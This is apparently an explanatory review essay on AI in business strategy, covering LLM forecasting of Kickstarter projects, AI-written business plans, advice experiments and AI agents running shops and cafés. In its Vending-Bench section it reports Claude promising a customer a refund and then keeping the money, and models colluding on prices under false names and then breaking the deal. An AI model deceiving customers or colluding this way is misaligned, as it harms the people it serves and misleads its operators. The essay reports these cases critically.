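The 435 pairs also make the sample look larger than it is, since they all come from the same 30 projects. The researchers redrew the sample at random 10,000 times to see how much the scores depended on which projects were included. Gemini's lead over the manager crowd was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best expert had a p-value of 0.063, which misses the usual standard of 0.05 but meets the looser 0.10 that the paper uses. Gemini was also picked as the best of 19 models after the scores were in, so its score probably reflects some luck.

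On a second batch of 26 projects, Gemini's correlation fell to 0.63, and that of GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model, fell from 0.71 to 0.49. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 0.69. This batch was harder because 15 percent of its pairs differed by $100 or less, compared with 5 percent in the first. No people forecast the second batch, so the comparison with human forecasters still depends on one set of 30 projects.

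The models differed widely, and not always as expected. Anthropic's two models came near the bottom despite doing well on most common tests, and the smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, explained about a third of the variation between models, whereas scores on a test of general knowledge explained almost none. Csaszar and colleagues take this as a sign that foresight depends more on reasoning than on recall. This is weak evidence at best, because it comes from 19 models from only a few families.

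### How hard the task was

The paper lists each project's product type and how much it raised, so a very crude forecasting rule can be tested on the same projects. Seventeen of the 30 projects were apps, websites or other software. The other 13 were physical products, which raised more than 95 percent of the money. The rule is to pick a physical product over software and toss a coin when both projects are the same type. It gets 192 of the 221 mixed pairs right, and coin tosses would get about 107 of the other 214. The total is about 299 of 435 pairs, or 69 percent, slightly better than the best expert.

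This rule also gets about 67 percent on the second batch, so it doesn't only fit results that were already known. The people in the study were therefore a weak benchmark. They may have missed the rule because they had little experience of crowdfunding, or because the summaries left out that the projects were on Kickstarter.

Gemini did more than follow the rule. Even if it got the same 192 mixed pairs right, it must also have ordered about 152 of the other 214 (71 percent) correctly, which required telling popular gadgets from unpopular ones using only written descriptions.

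The manager crowd ranked the projects little better than chance, yet its top five would have captured 85 percent of the money that the real top five raised, far more than the best expert's. This is because two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised $910,610 together, over two-thirds of the total for all 30. A forecaster could capture more than 83 percent only by placing both in the top five, which the crowd and eleven of the models did. The best expert ranked the field better overall but did not have both near the top, so an investor would rather have had the crowd's list. But a measure that depends so heavily on two products is weak evidence of who would do better next time.

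### Crowds and mixed teams

Combining forecasts did little to improve accuracy here, although averaging usually helps because different forecasters' mistakes partly cancel out. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best expert's gave a correlation of 0.67, below Gemini's own 0.74. Combining all the models also did worse than Gemini alone, as did combining all the people. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but the gain over Gemini alone was not statistically significant.

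Their warning of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who checks a better forecaster's work makes it worse, goes a little further than this experiment supports. If a rise of 0.03 is not significant, a fall of 0.07 on 30 projects isn't firm evidence either. The researchers also only averaged finished rankings, so the expert never read Gemini's reasoning and had no chance to point out omissions.

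Asking one model repeatedly did not help much either, for a reason that is easy to put in numbers. If *n* forecasts all have a correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten runs of one model with an *r* of 0.9 are worth 10/9.1, or about 1.1. When the researchers ran four of the weaker models ten times each, the average change in accuracy was close to zero.

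Combining models has worked better in forecasting contests that range well beyond business. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Schoenegger and others in which the pooled forecasts of several language models were about as accurate as those of a human crowd. They also cite work in which models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than specialists did. The Kickstarter result therefore fits a wider pattern of models matching or beating people at forecasting, although matching a crowd is a lower standard than beating the best individual forecasters.

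### Investors who screened with algorithms

Venture capital firms started using algorithms to choose startups well before current language models existed. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) compared the choices of firms that adopted these tools with those of firms that did not. He measured how closely each startup's business description resembled those of earlier venture-backed companies in the same industry. Firms that adopted the tools moved towards startups that resembled earlier ones, and within that group they became better at avoiding failures. But they also became less likely to pick the rare great successes, such as companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents.

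An invented example shows how this could be a bad trade. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 startups. Ten fail, nine return $1.5 million each and one returns $50 million, for a total of $63.5 million. With an algorithm's help, six fail and the other 14 return $1.5 million each. The fund picks a survivor 70 percent of the time instead of 50, but its total return falls to $21 million.

Firms that bought these tools might have wanted safer investments anyway. To address this, Bonelli used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, as he explains in an HEC Paris interview, *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*. Cheaper computing led to many more software and web startups, so investors in those industries had more startups to screen and a stronger reason to automate. It may also have changed the kinds of startups people founded, which weakens the method, but the method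 still makes the firms' existing preferences a less likely explanation.

Bonelli's result is what Felin would predict for a technology that relies on past data. Bonelli says these tools help investors forecast outcomes that are frequent in historical data, and that breakthroughs are not. But the tools searched for numerical patterns in the records of past startups. A language model has also been trained on a vast amount of writing about what people buy and complain about, so it might recognise an unusual product that meets a common need. Eleven models in the tournament identified both of the big Kickstarter successes. However, a better vacuum cleaner is not really the sort of breakthrough Bonelli had in mind, so the tournament doesn't settle his worry about rare successes.

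Other research is more favorable to algorithms. *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, a summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that data tools lead investors to startups outside the usual networks, and that these startups succeed at unusually high rates. After a data-driven investor first enters a region with little venture capital, investment activity there rises by roughly 10 to 30 percent. These results are compatible with the less favorable ones, because an algorithm could find a familiar kind of business in an unfamiliar town.

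### When judges disagree

Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, found that forecasters can lose useful information when they reduce a group's opinions to one best estimate, as they normally do. He studied 2,650 startups in 67 competitions, where at least three judges separately scored each startup from 1 to 7. Among startups with the same average score, those that divided the judges tended to do better. He measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if five judges all give one startup a 4 and give another 7, 7, 4, 1 and 1, both average 4, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 3 for the second. When disagreement was 20 percent above its average level, the startup went on to raise about a third more funding and was slightly more likely to have at least $1 million in yearly revenue.

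Like Felin, Gius explains this by arguing that ideas everyone agrees on give no lasting advantage. But judges also disagree because they are careless or have misunderstood the pitch, and that kind of disagreement should not predict success. He therefore measured how much each startup's description differed from all the others. Among the half of startups with less distinctive descriptions, disagreement no longer predicted revenue or the chance of a successful sale or stock-market listing. It still predicted funding, perhaps because many venture firms will invest when a single partner is enthusiastic.

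In a 2025 study in *Strategy Science*, Gius found that divisive startups were no more likely than others to close down, which suggests that they aren't simply riskier. The study shows only a correlation, and about half the startups came from one contest in Arizona. For most of the startups, the chance of a sale or stock market listing was itself a forecast by PitchBook, a data company.

The finding complicates Csaszar and colleagues' claim that consistency is an advantage of language models. Most versions of GPT-5 produced Kickstarter rankings that correlated at 0.80 or more with one another, while the three experts agreed only weakly. That consistency probably helps with conventional products, because much of the human disagreement about them is noise, but if five copies of a model all give a strange product a 4, their agreement would hide the fact that two good judges love it. A firm could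 ask a model to play a virtual panel of judges with different backgrounds, as Csaszar suggests, but the panel's disagreements would have to predict success as those of real judges do, and the tournament did not test whether they would.

### From a forecast to a choice

Choosing between the accounting firm's two plans would be harder for a model than the tournament was. Half of the first 30 projects raised less than $2,500 and the top one raised $481,926, so many of the pairs compared a near-total failure with a hit. Founders don't usually struggle with choices like that. By the time they have to decide between two plans, somebody has rejected the weakest ones, and the accounting firm's founders expect the same $1.8 million a year from either. Closer options are harder to rank, so a model that gets 79 percent of Kickstarter pairs right should do worse on the pairs that a board argues about.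 It would be most useful earlier, for sorting a few hundred proposals into those worth reading and those not. Csaszar and colleagues recommend much the same use.

Money raised is also an incomplete measure of a venture's success, because a campaign can bring in $400,000 and still lose money on every unit it ships. Most of the campaigns had been running for weeks when the forecasters saw the summaries, so a good part of the money may already have been pledged, whereas the founders have to decide before they have a product to show.

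The projects in each pair also belonged to different teams, and nothing the forecasters wrote could affect how much either raised. The founders need to know how their own team would do under each of two plans. That depends on how well they carry out the plan, and a founder who hates managing salespeople may fail with a plan that would have worked for someone else. The tournament measured only how outside buyers responded, and the paper gives acquisitions as a case where a forecast would also have to cover the firm's own ability to make the plan work.

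Rivals can change the outcome too. Csaszar and colleagues expect that once good forecasts are easy to get, firms will compete on private data, on how they frame their questions and on how fast they act. Suppose three accounting startups ask the same model the same question, and each gets a forecast that selling to freelancers will bring in 10,000 customers. If all three act on it, they will have to share those customers, so each will get fewer than the forecast predicted.

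## Writing plans and advising managers

A forecast can help the founders of the accounting firm compare plans, but somebody has to write the plans first. Language models can do this readily, and researchers have tested them in three ways. Some asked judges to rate the plans, others looked at whether a model's advice changed what managers proposed, and a few measured whether firms that received the advice earned more. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. An investor might admire its plan for selling to freelancers while the founders ignore it, or the founders might adopt the plan and lose money. Earnings are the best evidence of a good strategy, but they are slow and expensive to measure, so most of the research relies on ratings.

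### Plans rated by investors

For *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim obtained 309 applications to a European accelerator that gave each startup it accepted €30,000, office space and mentoring. Applicants had to describe a problem, a solution, a market and a go-to-market strategy. The researchers randomly picked five applications that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected. For each one, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest.

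They then recruited 250 people with experience of investing in private companies. Each person rated all ten businesses, seeing either the entrepreneur's plan or the model's, chosen at random and without a label. The researchers had first used a language model to correct the entrepreneurs' grammar and spelling so that errors wouldn't affect the ratings.

GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the entrepreneurs' plans. Evaluators recommended accepting about 62 percent of the model's plans and 57 percent of the entrepreneurs', and rated their likelihood of investing at 49 out of 100 for the model's plans and 47 for the entrepreneurs'. The advantage came entirely from startups that the accelerator had rejected. The table gives approximate average ratings in standard deviations, with the rejected entrepreneurs' own plans set at zero.

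| Who wrote the plan | Rejected startups | Accepted startups |
|---|---|---|
| The entrepreneur | 0 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, from the entrepreneur's problem | 0.29 | 0.55 |

GPT-3.5 wrote every plan in the bottom row, and the entrepreneurs supplied only the problem. The plans for accepted startups still scored 0.26 higher, almost half of the original gap. With five startups in each column, one or two unusual cases could have produced this difference. But it fits Sako's point about framing, since GPT-3.5 didn't have to find a problem worth solving.

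The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 as a judge, on 138 plans from a business school's startup competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the investors on the panel. The University of Texas business school's account of the research, Texas McCombs' *Need a Business Plan?*, points out that the investors agreed less with one another than the model did with them. That is true, but it compares an average with individuals, and averages are steadier. Agreement between individual investors was 0.25, and about four of them judged each plan. Two separate panels of four would therefore be expected to agree at about

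4 × 0.25 / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57

so the model did roughly as well as a second panel would have done. For a competition with hundreds of entries, that is still a useful and very cheap first reader. It agreed with the investors most about the financial plan (0.57) and least about how innovative the idea was (0.21). Ketkar also told Texas McCombs that the AI was better at predicting which plan would ultimately succeed. The 0.52 doesn't support that claim, because it measures agreement with judges and not what became of the startups.

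### Ideas from a crowd and from GPT-4

*The Crowdless Future* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared business ideas from GPT-4 with ideas from a crowd. The researchers ran a public contest for ideas in the circular economy, where companies reuse materials that they would otherwise throw away. The contest attracted 125 people from various industries, and the researchers prompted GPT-4 to produce ideas for the same contest. Then 300 evaluators each judged 13 ideas from a pool of 234.

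The crowd's ideas were more novel than those written with GPT-4, both on average and when comparing only the most novel ideas from each group. The ideas written with GPT-4 scored higher on strategic viability, financial and environmental value, and overall quality. GPT-4 did best when prompted to make each idea different from its earlier ones. The magazine Entrepreneur reports that the crowd's 125 ideas took 2,520 hours of work and cost $2,555, while 730 ideas from GPT-4 took 5.5 hours and cost $27.01. Each human idea therefore took 20 hours and cost about $20, while each AI idea took less than half a minute and cost 4 cents.

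*The Crowdless Future* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2023), the working paper of the same study, offers an explanation for this pattern. A language model tends towards the most frequent patterns in its training text, and later training on people's preferences moves it towards a consensus view that most readers will accept. That later training also makes the ratings in both experiments a doubtful test, because developers had already trained the model to produce text that people rate highly.

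Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Judges would probably rate newer models higher, since they write and reason better. Later research has mostly covered different questions. The Kickstarter tournament tested newer models on forecasting, and other studies examined how managers use advice and whether it suits their firm.

### What managers did with the advice

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, built Aristotle, an AI system designed for strategy. It follows Felin's school of thought, in which strategy starts from a causal theory. The full system has ten agents that help a manager state a problem, develop theories about it and test them. In their December 2024 experiment, the researchers used a simpler version with three agents. The first read each message and passed it either to the second, which proposed theories, or to the third,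 which explained and coached. All three ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model at the time.

The researchers recruited 976 managers through Prolific and showed them a three-minute video about this approach. Each manager then wrote at least 250 words on how to build a profitable technology startup that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years, and estimated its chance of success. Next, everybody revised their answer. The researchers had randomly assigned each manager to do this alone, with an ordinary GPT-4o chat window or with the three-agent system. Both chat windows carried the name Aristotle, so that neither group would expect more from its assistant. Two experts scored the answers from before and after the revision without knowing who had received help. In an online appendix, Camuffo and colleagues give these averages:

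| Group | Quality (1 to 5) | Chance of success, experts' estimate | Chance of success, managers' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (328 managers) | 2.57 → 2.74 | 36% → 40% | 63% → 68% |
| GPT-4o chat (322) | 2.60 → 3.04 | 37% → 48% | 64% → 72% |
| Three-agent system (326) | 2.70 → 2.83 | 39% → 43% | 63% → 72% |

The ordinary chat window improved the plans, but the specialised system did no better than letting managers revise alone. The researchers deliberately made the test hard for their own system by choosing a simple problem and removing seven of its agents, so the full version might do better.

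Managers who used either kind of AI became more optimistic than those who worked alone, and Camuffo and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies overconfidence. The averages support that conclusion for the three-agent system but not clearly for GPT-4o. Before revising, managers rated their chances about 26 percentage points higher than the experts did. In the GPT-4o group, this gap shrank by three to four points because the experts' estimates rose more than the managers' did. In the three-agent group, it grew by about five points.

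The average estimated chance of success for the revised plans was 44 percent from the experts, 71 percent from the managers, and about 20 percent from two newer language models. Nobody built any of the startups, so there is no way to tell which estimate was closest.

The researchers also used a seven-point questionnaire scale to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without examining it. Compared with the managers who worked alone, it rose by 0.37 points in the GPT-4o group, whose plans had improved most, and by 0.18 in the three-agent group. Deferring to an adviser makes sense if the adviser is better at the task, but it is dangerous when the advice is wrong. The researchers planted no wrong answer in this task, so the study did not test whether managers would catch one.

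The three-agent system helped some managers more than others. For those with at least ten years of managerial experience, it raised quality by 0.42 points more than revising alone did. These managers' confidence in their theories also rose, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, although the paper describes the result as improvement without inflated confidence. Their automation bias, however, did not rise measurably. Managers with doctorates showed no measurable gain in quality, but their estimates of their own success rose by 8.4 percentage points more than those of similar managers without AI.

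The chat records suggest a reason. Of the managers with doctorates who used the three-agent system, 64 percent sent only one query, compared with 34 percent of those who used GPT-4o. They were also more likely to hand over the whole task, while experienced managers more often asked the system to evaluate or improve what they had written. Across all users, requests to do the whole task fell from 32 percent of first queries to 19 percent of third queries, so people who kept using the system tended to start collaborating with it.

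These results don't establish that examining advice leads to better strategy or that deferring to it leads to overconfidence, because the managers chose for themselves how to use the system. Those who examined its advice may have been better managers to begin with. The groups are also small, with 184 experienced managers and 113 with doctorates spread over the three conditions. A stronger test would randomly require some managers to write down their objections before they could accept a suggestion.

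### A consulting task with a right answer

An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group did include a task that people could get wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave GPT-4 to a randomly chosen subset of 758 consultants. Some of the consultants had to think of ideas for a new shoe, segment its market and write marketing text. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of these tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40 percent better.

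The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet was misleading unless the consultant also read the notes carefully. About 84 percent of those without AI chose the right brand, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with GPT-4. But graders thought the recommendations written with GPT-4 were better, even those that named the wrong brand.

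The shoe tasks mostly involved execution and method, while choosing a brand to invest in was a decision about direction. It was also the only task where the researchers could check the answer, and AI made the recommendations more convincing but less often correct. The investors who rated the accelerator plans had no right answers to compare them with, so they could not have noticed if the same thing was happening. A model from 2026 might well read the interview notes properly and choose the right brand. But wrong recommendations looked as good to the consultants as right ones, which would remain a problem with any model that sometimes fails.

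### An adviser for small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some owners a GPT-4-based adviser they could consult on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. They then tracked the firms' revenues and profits over five months.

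On average, the adviser made no measurable difference. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. If half the firms gain 15 percent and the other half lose 8, the average gain is 3.5 percent, which is hard to detect when small firms' sales vary so much from month to month.

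This is the reverse of the result for the accelerator plans, where GPT-3.5 helped the weakest applicants most. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it seems especially important that a model can rewrite a whole plan and the judge sees only the result, while the owner of a struggling shop has to decide which of the adviser's suggestions suit the shop and then carry them out. Somebody who is bad at running a business may be bad at this too.

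An early version of the paper put the losses down to struggling owners asking about harder problems. A later version points to the advice they chose to follow, which was often generic, such as cutting prices and advertising more. Suppose a shop buys an item for 90 shillings and sells it for 100. A 5 percent discount halves its profit on each sale, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same total profit. If the shop bought the item for 50 shillings, the same discount would reduce its profit on each sale by only a tenth. An adviser therefore has to know a shop's profit margin to judge whether cutting prices is good advice.

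### The same advice for every firm

In 2026, researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that language models often fail to adjust their advice in this way. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes how they asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two solutions to each of a series of business dilemmas. These included whether a company should put long-term growth ahead of short-term growth, and whether it should use technology to replace workers or to help them do their jobs. The researchers expected the choices to vary with the situation over 15,000 simulations.

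The models mostly made the same choices whatever the situation. They favoured the option that sounded more modern, such as helping workers rather than replacing them. This preference often remained when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the advantages and disadvantages of each option. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose and recommended both. The researchers call advice that follows these preferences "trendslop", and warn that it can sound closely tailored to a company while steering every company in the same direction.

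They trace the problem to the training text, where words like "augmentation" usually appear favourably and words like "commoditization" unfavourably. McBride (2026) makes a related argument in *Strategy Science*, calling language models "mean articulation machines" because their successes and failures both follow from how often something occurs in the training data. This is close to Felin's objection about averages. The finding is harder to dismiss as out of date than the older experiments because it covers GPT-5.

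Giving everyone the same answer can be right, as when a doctor tells every smoker to stop. If most companies think too little about the long term, a model that always recommends the long term will usually be right. The experiment shows that the models responded little to the details of each case, but it can't show how often they were wrong, because the dilemmas had no agreed answers. Human consultants also follow fashions. Rogelberg mentions the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consultants often give clients no more than an "impression of value". A fair comparison would require giving consultants the same dilemmas and checking whether their answers varied more.

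Still, advice that never changes gives a company no information about its own situation. The founders of the accounting firm could check for this by describing their firm to a model twice, once with founders who know 3,000 freelancers and dislike managing salespeople, and once with founders who spent ten years selling to finance departments. If the model recommends the same customers both times, it probably isn't using those facts, even if it mentions them often.

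The Esade researchers think models are more useful for suggesting alternatives and finding blind spots than for making the choice. The accelerator study includes an example, in which Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim described to GPT-4 a business school that had received a billion dollars and planned to reposition itself around technology and entrepreneurship. They asked for criticism and got 15 objections, including the risk that a curriculum built around current technology would soon be obsolete. Bad objections do little harm because managers can quickly dismiss them, whereas following a bad plan may ruin the company. Employees may also avoid criticising the chief executive's favourite idea because they fear for their careers. That doesn't apply to a model, though its training may still incline it to agree with whoever is asking.

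### What a good-looking plan is worth

Ratings of business plans contain some information. The investors in the accelerator study gave higher scores to the entrepreneurs whom the accelerator had accepted, but the accelerator had also judged them largely on their applications, so this mostly shows that two groups of readers agreed. If investors' ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with a startup's later success, which is a generous assumption, GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.14 standard deviations in ratings would correspond to about 0.04 standard deviations in success. This estimate also assumes that the model earned its higher ratings through the qualities that make a business succeed, and the wrong but well-liked recommendations at the Boston Consulting Group are a reason to doubt that.

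AI may also make ratings less informative. A good plan used to be indirect evidence that a founder knew the market, because describing a market in detail probably took weeks of study. A plan that a model writes for 4 cents doesn't show that the founder has this knowledge. In the accelerator study, having GPT-3.5 rewrite the rejected applications closed about half the ratings gap between them and the accepted ones, although the applicants had learned nothing more about their customers. An accelerator that kept selecting by written plan would find it harder to tell the two groups apart, and would have to rely more on evidence a model can't generate, such as paying customers.

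A polished plan from a current model is decent evidence that nothing obvious is missing, which is useful, especially to founders who have never written one, but it is weak evidence that the plan is the right one to follow. If the accounting firm's founders ask a model for a plan to sell to freelancers and then for a plan to sell to companies, both will be convincing. They have money for only one launch, and the quality of the writing won't help them choose between the two.

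## AI systems running a business on their own

An investor may need only an afternoon to judge a plan for selling accounting software to freelancers, but carrying it out takes a year or more. During that time, somebody has to set prices, answer customers, pay suppliers and notice when something has gone wrong. If an AI agent running the firm makes 30 decisions a day and one in a thousand is an expensive mistake, it will make about 11 such mistakes a year, and each one can spoil the decisions that follow.

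The agent also has to know when to give up on the plan. If the founders expected five sales a day, a single day with two is weak evidence against the plan, because chance alone would produce a day that bad about one time in eight. If they expected 35 sales in a week and get 14, chance is no longer a believable explanation. The agent will never learn whether its plan works if it cuts prices after every bad day, but if it waits too long, it will spend the launch money on something customers don't want.

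Much of the evidence on how agents cope with running a business comes from Andon Labs, a small San Francisco company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of the company's founders, explains that Andon Labs wanted to know whether an agent could keep making coherent decisions over a long period, which its answers to questions about business don't show.

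### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The instructions, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes in part, told Claude that it owned a vending machine, that it should generate profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs staff restocked it for an hourly fee and, without telling Claude, also acted as the wholesaler. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

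Claudius lost money running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 per six cans, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from selling a batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid.

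Claudius also had trouble sticking to a decision. It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its answer would have been correct as advice, since it identified both the problem and the right remedy.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The shop opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in this phase. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look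 up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were now realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it miscalculated the gap between its $15,000 quarterly target and revenue so far of $2,649.20 as $12,287.25, an error of $63.55. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same blind spots as the agent it was supposed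 to check.

Customers could still trick the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine to test, talked the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

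Anthropic blames much of this on training that rewards models for being helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. That is plausible, and developers could probably correct it with further training. It is harder to say whether Claudius was good at finding a market. It was free to sell unusual goods, but customers suggested both changes it made to its business in the first phase, which were selling metal cubes and taking orders in advance.

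### A simulated year of vending

Testing in real shops is slow and each shop is different, so Andon Labs also uses a simulation where many models can start from the same conditions. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

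TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives results for three models from around the start of 2026. GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, so the best of the three reached about 13 percent of that. But Andon Labs calculated that figure knowing how the simulation works. A fairer comparison would put shopkeepers through the same simulated year without that knowledge, and they might finish with much less.

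Some of Claude's lead came from bad behaviour. It promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and cheated customers in the simulation could not warn others. A real shop that did this would lose business, so the score partly reflects a strategy that works only in the simulation.

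In a newer version, several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, each ran a vending machine on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This can't be compared with the earlier $8,017 to measure progress, because both the location and the competition had changed. Unlike the crowdfunding forecasts, this version tests how a plan fares when rivals respond to it.

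### Luna's shop and Mona's café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). They wanted to find out which parts of the job an agent can't yet do, and said they had no plans for a chain of shops.

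Luna had far more freedom than Claudius. The trade magazine blooloop reports that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. Luna settled on a sort of gift shop selling candles, board games, snacks and books, several of them about the dangers of AI. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

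The founders were right. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of Claude, so the AI manager cost about as much as the shop took in.

The shop probably lost more than these figures show. If it took in $20,000 and its funds still fell by nearly $40,000, it spent almost $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves little more than $22,000 for stock, decorating and two people's wages, even if Andon Labs paid for Claude separately. Other funds must have covered some of the costs.

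Takings of $20,000 in five months are about $130 a day. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. If that figure meant sales, it was too low. For example, if half of each sale went on buying the goods, $500 in sales would cover the $250 daily rent but leave nothing for wages.

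Luna made some mistakes that any shopkeeper would catch. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, which normally sells for $25. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and little that anyone would need, problems that repricing the books wouldn't fix. Axel Backlund, the other founder, suggested in the spring that Luna could do each individual task but might lack some more strategic element.

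Luna was also a lenient employer and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy on lateness. The same problem arose with the discount codes. Both agents could easily write a sensible rule, but neither could be relied on to apply it a few weeks later.

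Sources disagree about how much Luna decides on its own. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it meets a broken tool or a strategic uncertainty. The SFGate reporter thought people had to approve everything. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and, according to etailment, has stepped in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. One clerk felt that he was practically running the shop himself alongside an AI with a checklist, and he sometimes ignored Luna's request to check the back room because it would leave the sales floor unattended. A complete log showing who made each decision would be better evidence than a post in the agent's name. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) sees no clear purpose in the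 shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The company certainly benefits from the attention, although losing money in public would be a strange way to promote an AI manager.

The company's café in Stockholm started better. Its agent, Mona, worked through the lease, listed urgent tasks, registered the food business and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of over $4,000 in the first 14 days. Mona sold one customer 300 vouchers for free coffee for $952, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If the total includes these two deals, they made up nearly a third of it. The novelty of an AI café may have attracted both buyers. "Boomed" overstates the result in any case, because the $4,000 is revenue before wages, rent and ingredients.

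Mona's purchases were stranger. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on an order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Without people on site who understood basic food preparation, the losses would have been larger. Neither experiment measures how much of the revenue depended on the staff.

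### Playing chief executive

Running a shop involves many small decisions and a few large ones. Business schools have long used simulations that focus on the large ones, and researchers now test language models on them.

In an early Cambridge experiment, 344 people, including senior executives at a South Asian bank and college students, played a game between February and July 2024 in which each ran a car company. The game was based on real data about prices, sales and shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Players tried to raise their company's market value for as long as possible without being fired by a virtual board. GPT-4o also played, but it struggled to avoid being fired because it coped badly with abrupt changes, one of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, said in an interview relayed by Entrepreneur. The model is now several generations old,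 so the result is mainly of historical interest.

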